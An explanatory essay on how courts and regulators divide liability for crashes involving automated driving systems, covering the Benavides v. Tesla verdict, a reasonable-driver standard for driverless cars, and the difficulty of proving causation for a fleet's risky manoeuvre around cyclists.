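Many automated driving systems need a driver to supervise them, so courts have to divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

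Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he wasn't looking at the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

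The verdict shows that a careless supervisor doesn't have to take all the blame. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A jury can divide responsibility by percentages, which a prosecutor choosing whom to charge can't do.

### What a reasonable driver would have done

A driverless taxi has no driver who, like McGee, could share the blame. Widen and Koopman propose that courts judge the computer much as they would a person. When an automated car causes a crash, the court would ask what an attentive and sober human driver would reasonably have done to prevent or reduce the harm. The company would be liable for the car's driving only if the car did worse than that, but the fleet's overall record, however good, would not excuse it.

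A jury could decide whether an automated car was at fault by comparing what it did with what a careful driver would have done. Jurors would not need to understand neural networks, and victims would avoid much of the cost of proving a software defect.

If a fleet of self-driving cars cut a city's road deaths from 20 a year to 10, it would be a success measured by total deaths. But if one of those ten deaths was a child killed when one of the fleet's cars drove past a stopped school bus, the company would be liable under Widen and Koopman's standard, because any careful driver would have stopped.

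The company is already rewarded for the ten lives a year its system saves, because crashes that don't happen produce no claims. Holding it liable for the failure is therefore less harsh than it may seem. Liability also doesn't take the cars off the road, so they can go on saving lives, and it gives the company a reason to fix the fault.

The reasonable-driver standard is too low for machines in some cases. A car with laser sensors might detect a pedestrian on an unlit road long before a human driver could. If the car failed to brake, a court that asked only what a person would have done might excuse it. The standard is a good minimum, but product liability law could also require a car to use the capabilities its maker built into it.

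### A trade-off that no single crash reveals

The standard works less well for the taxi company whose cars move half a metre towards a cyclist whenever a lorry draws level. Many careful drivers do the same, and the company can cite that in its defence. It wins if the jury thinks a reasonable driver would have moved over, but another jury might decide that a careful driver would have slowed down and let the lorry pass.

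Even if the injured cyclist wins that argument, she has to show that the move caused her injury. The fleet hits about 20 cyclists a year in these encounters, and would hit about 10 without the move. If R is the collision rate with the move divided by the rate without it, and nothing else distinguishes the crashes, the chance that the move caused any one of them is (R − 1) / R. Here R is 2, so the chance is 50%. British and American civil courts normally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, so a 50% chance would not be enough.

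| Cyclists hit each year | Extra collisions caused by the move | Chance that it caused any one collision | Cyclists who can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 47% | None |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | None |
| 21 | 11 | 52% | All 21 |

The company could injure ten more people a year and owe nothing for the move. If it caused one more collision, it would owe compensation to every injured cyclist, including the ten it would have hit anyway. Replaying a car's recordings in simulation without the move might show, in some cases, whether the move caused the collision. A court could also award each cyclist half of her losses. California's supreme court took a similar approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which let people harmed by a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each manufacturer's market share.

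No-fault insurance avoids the problem of proof. Under the British scheme, the insurer would pay the cyclists whether or not the half-metre move contributed to their injuries. But like the insurance discussed earlier, the scheme wouldn't make anyone explain or change the move.

The EU directive gives a cyclist a better chance of finding out, because a court could order the company to hand over its test results. But she would need to suspect a pattern and be able to afford to sue. Cooper and colleagues warn that suing a large manufacturer is often unrealistic for an individual victim, and they want regulators to have tools for examining such choices before anyone gets hurt. They note that in the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet safety standards.

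A regulator can look at all 20 collisions together, without having to prove which ten the move caused. The British Act requires the government to monitor how approved cars perform in general. The government could ask each company how often its cars would hit cyclists with and without such a move. The company would have to defend the figure it gave, and lying about it would be a crime.
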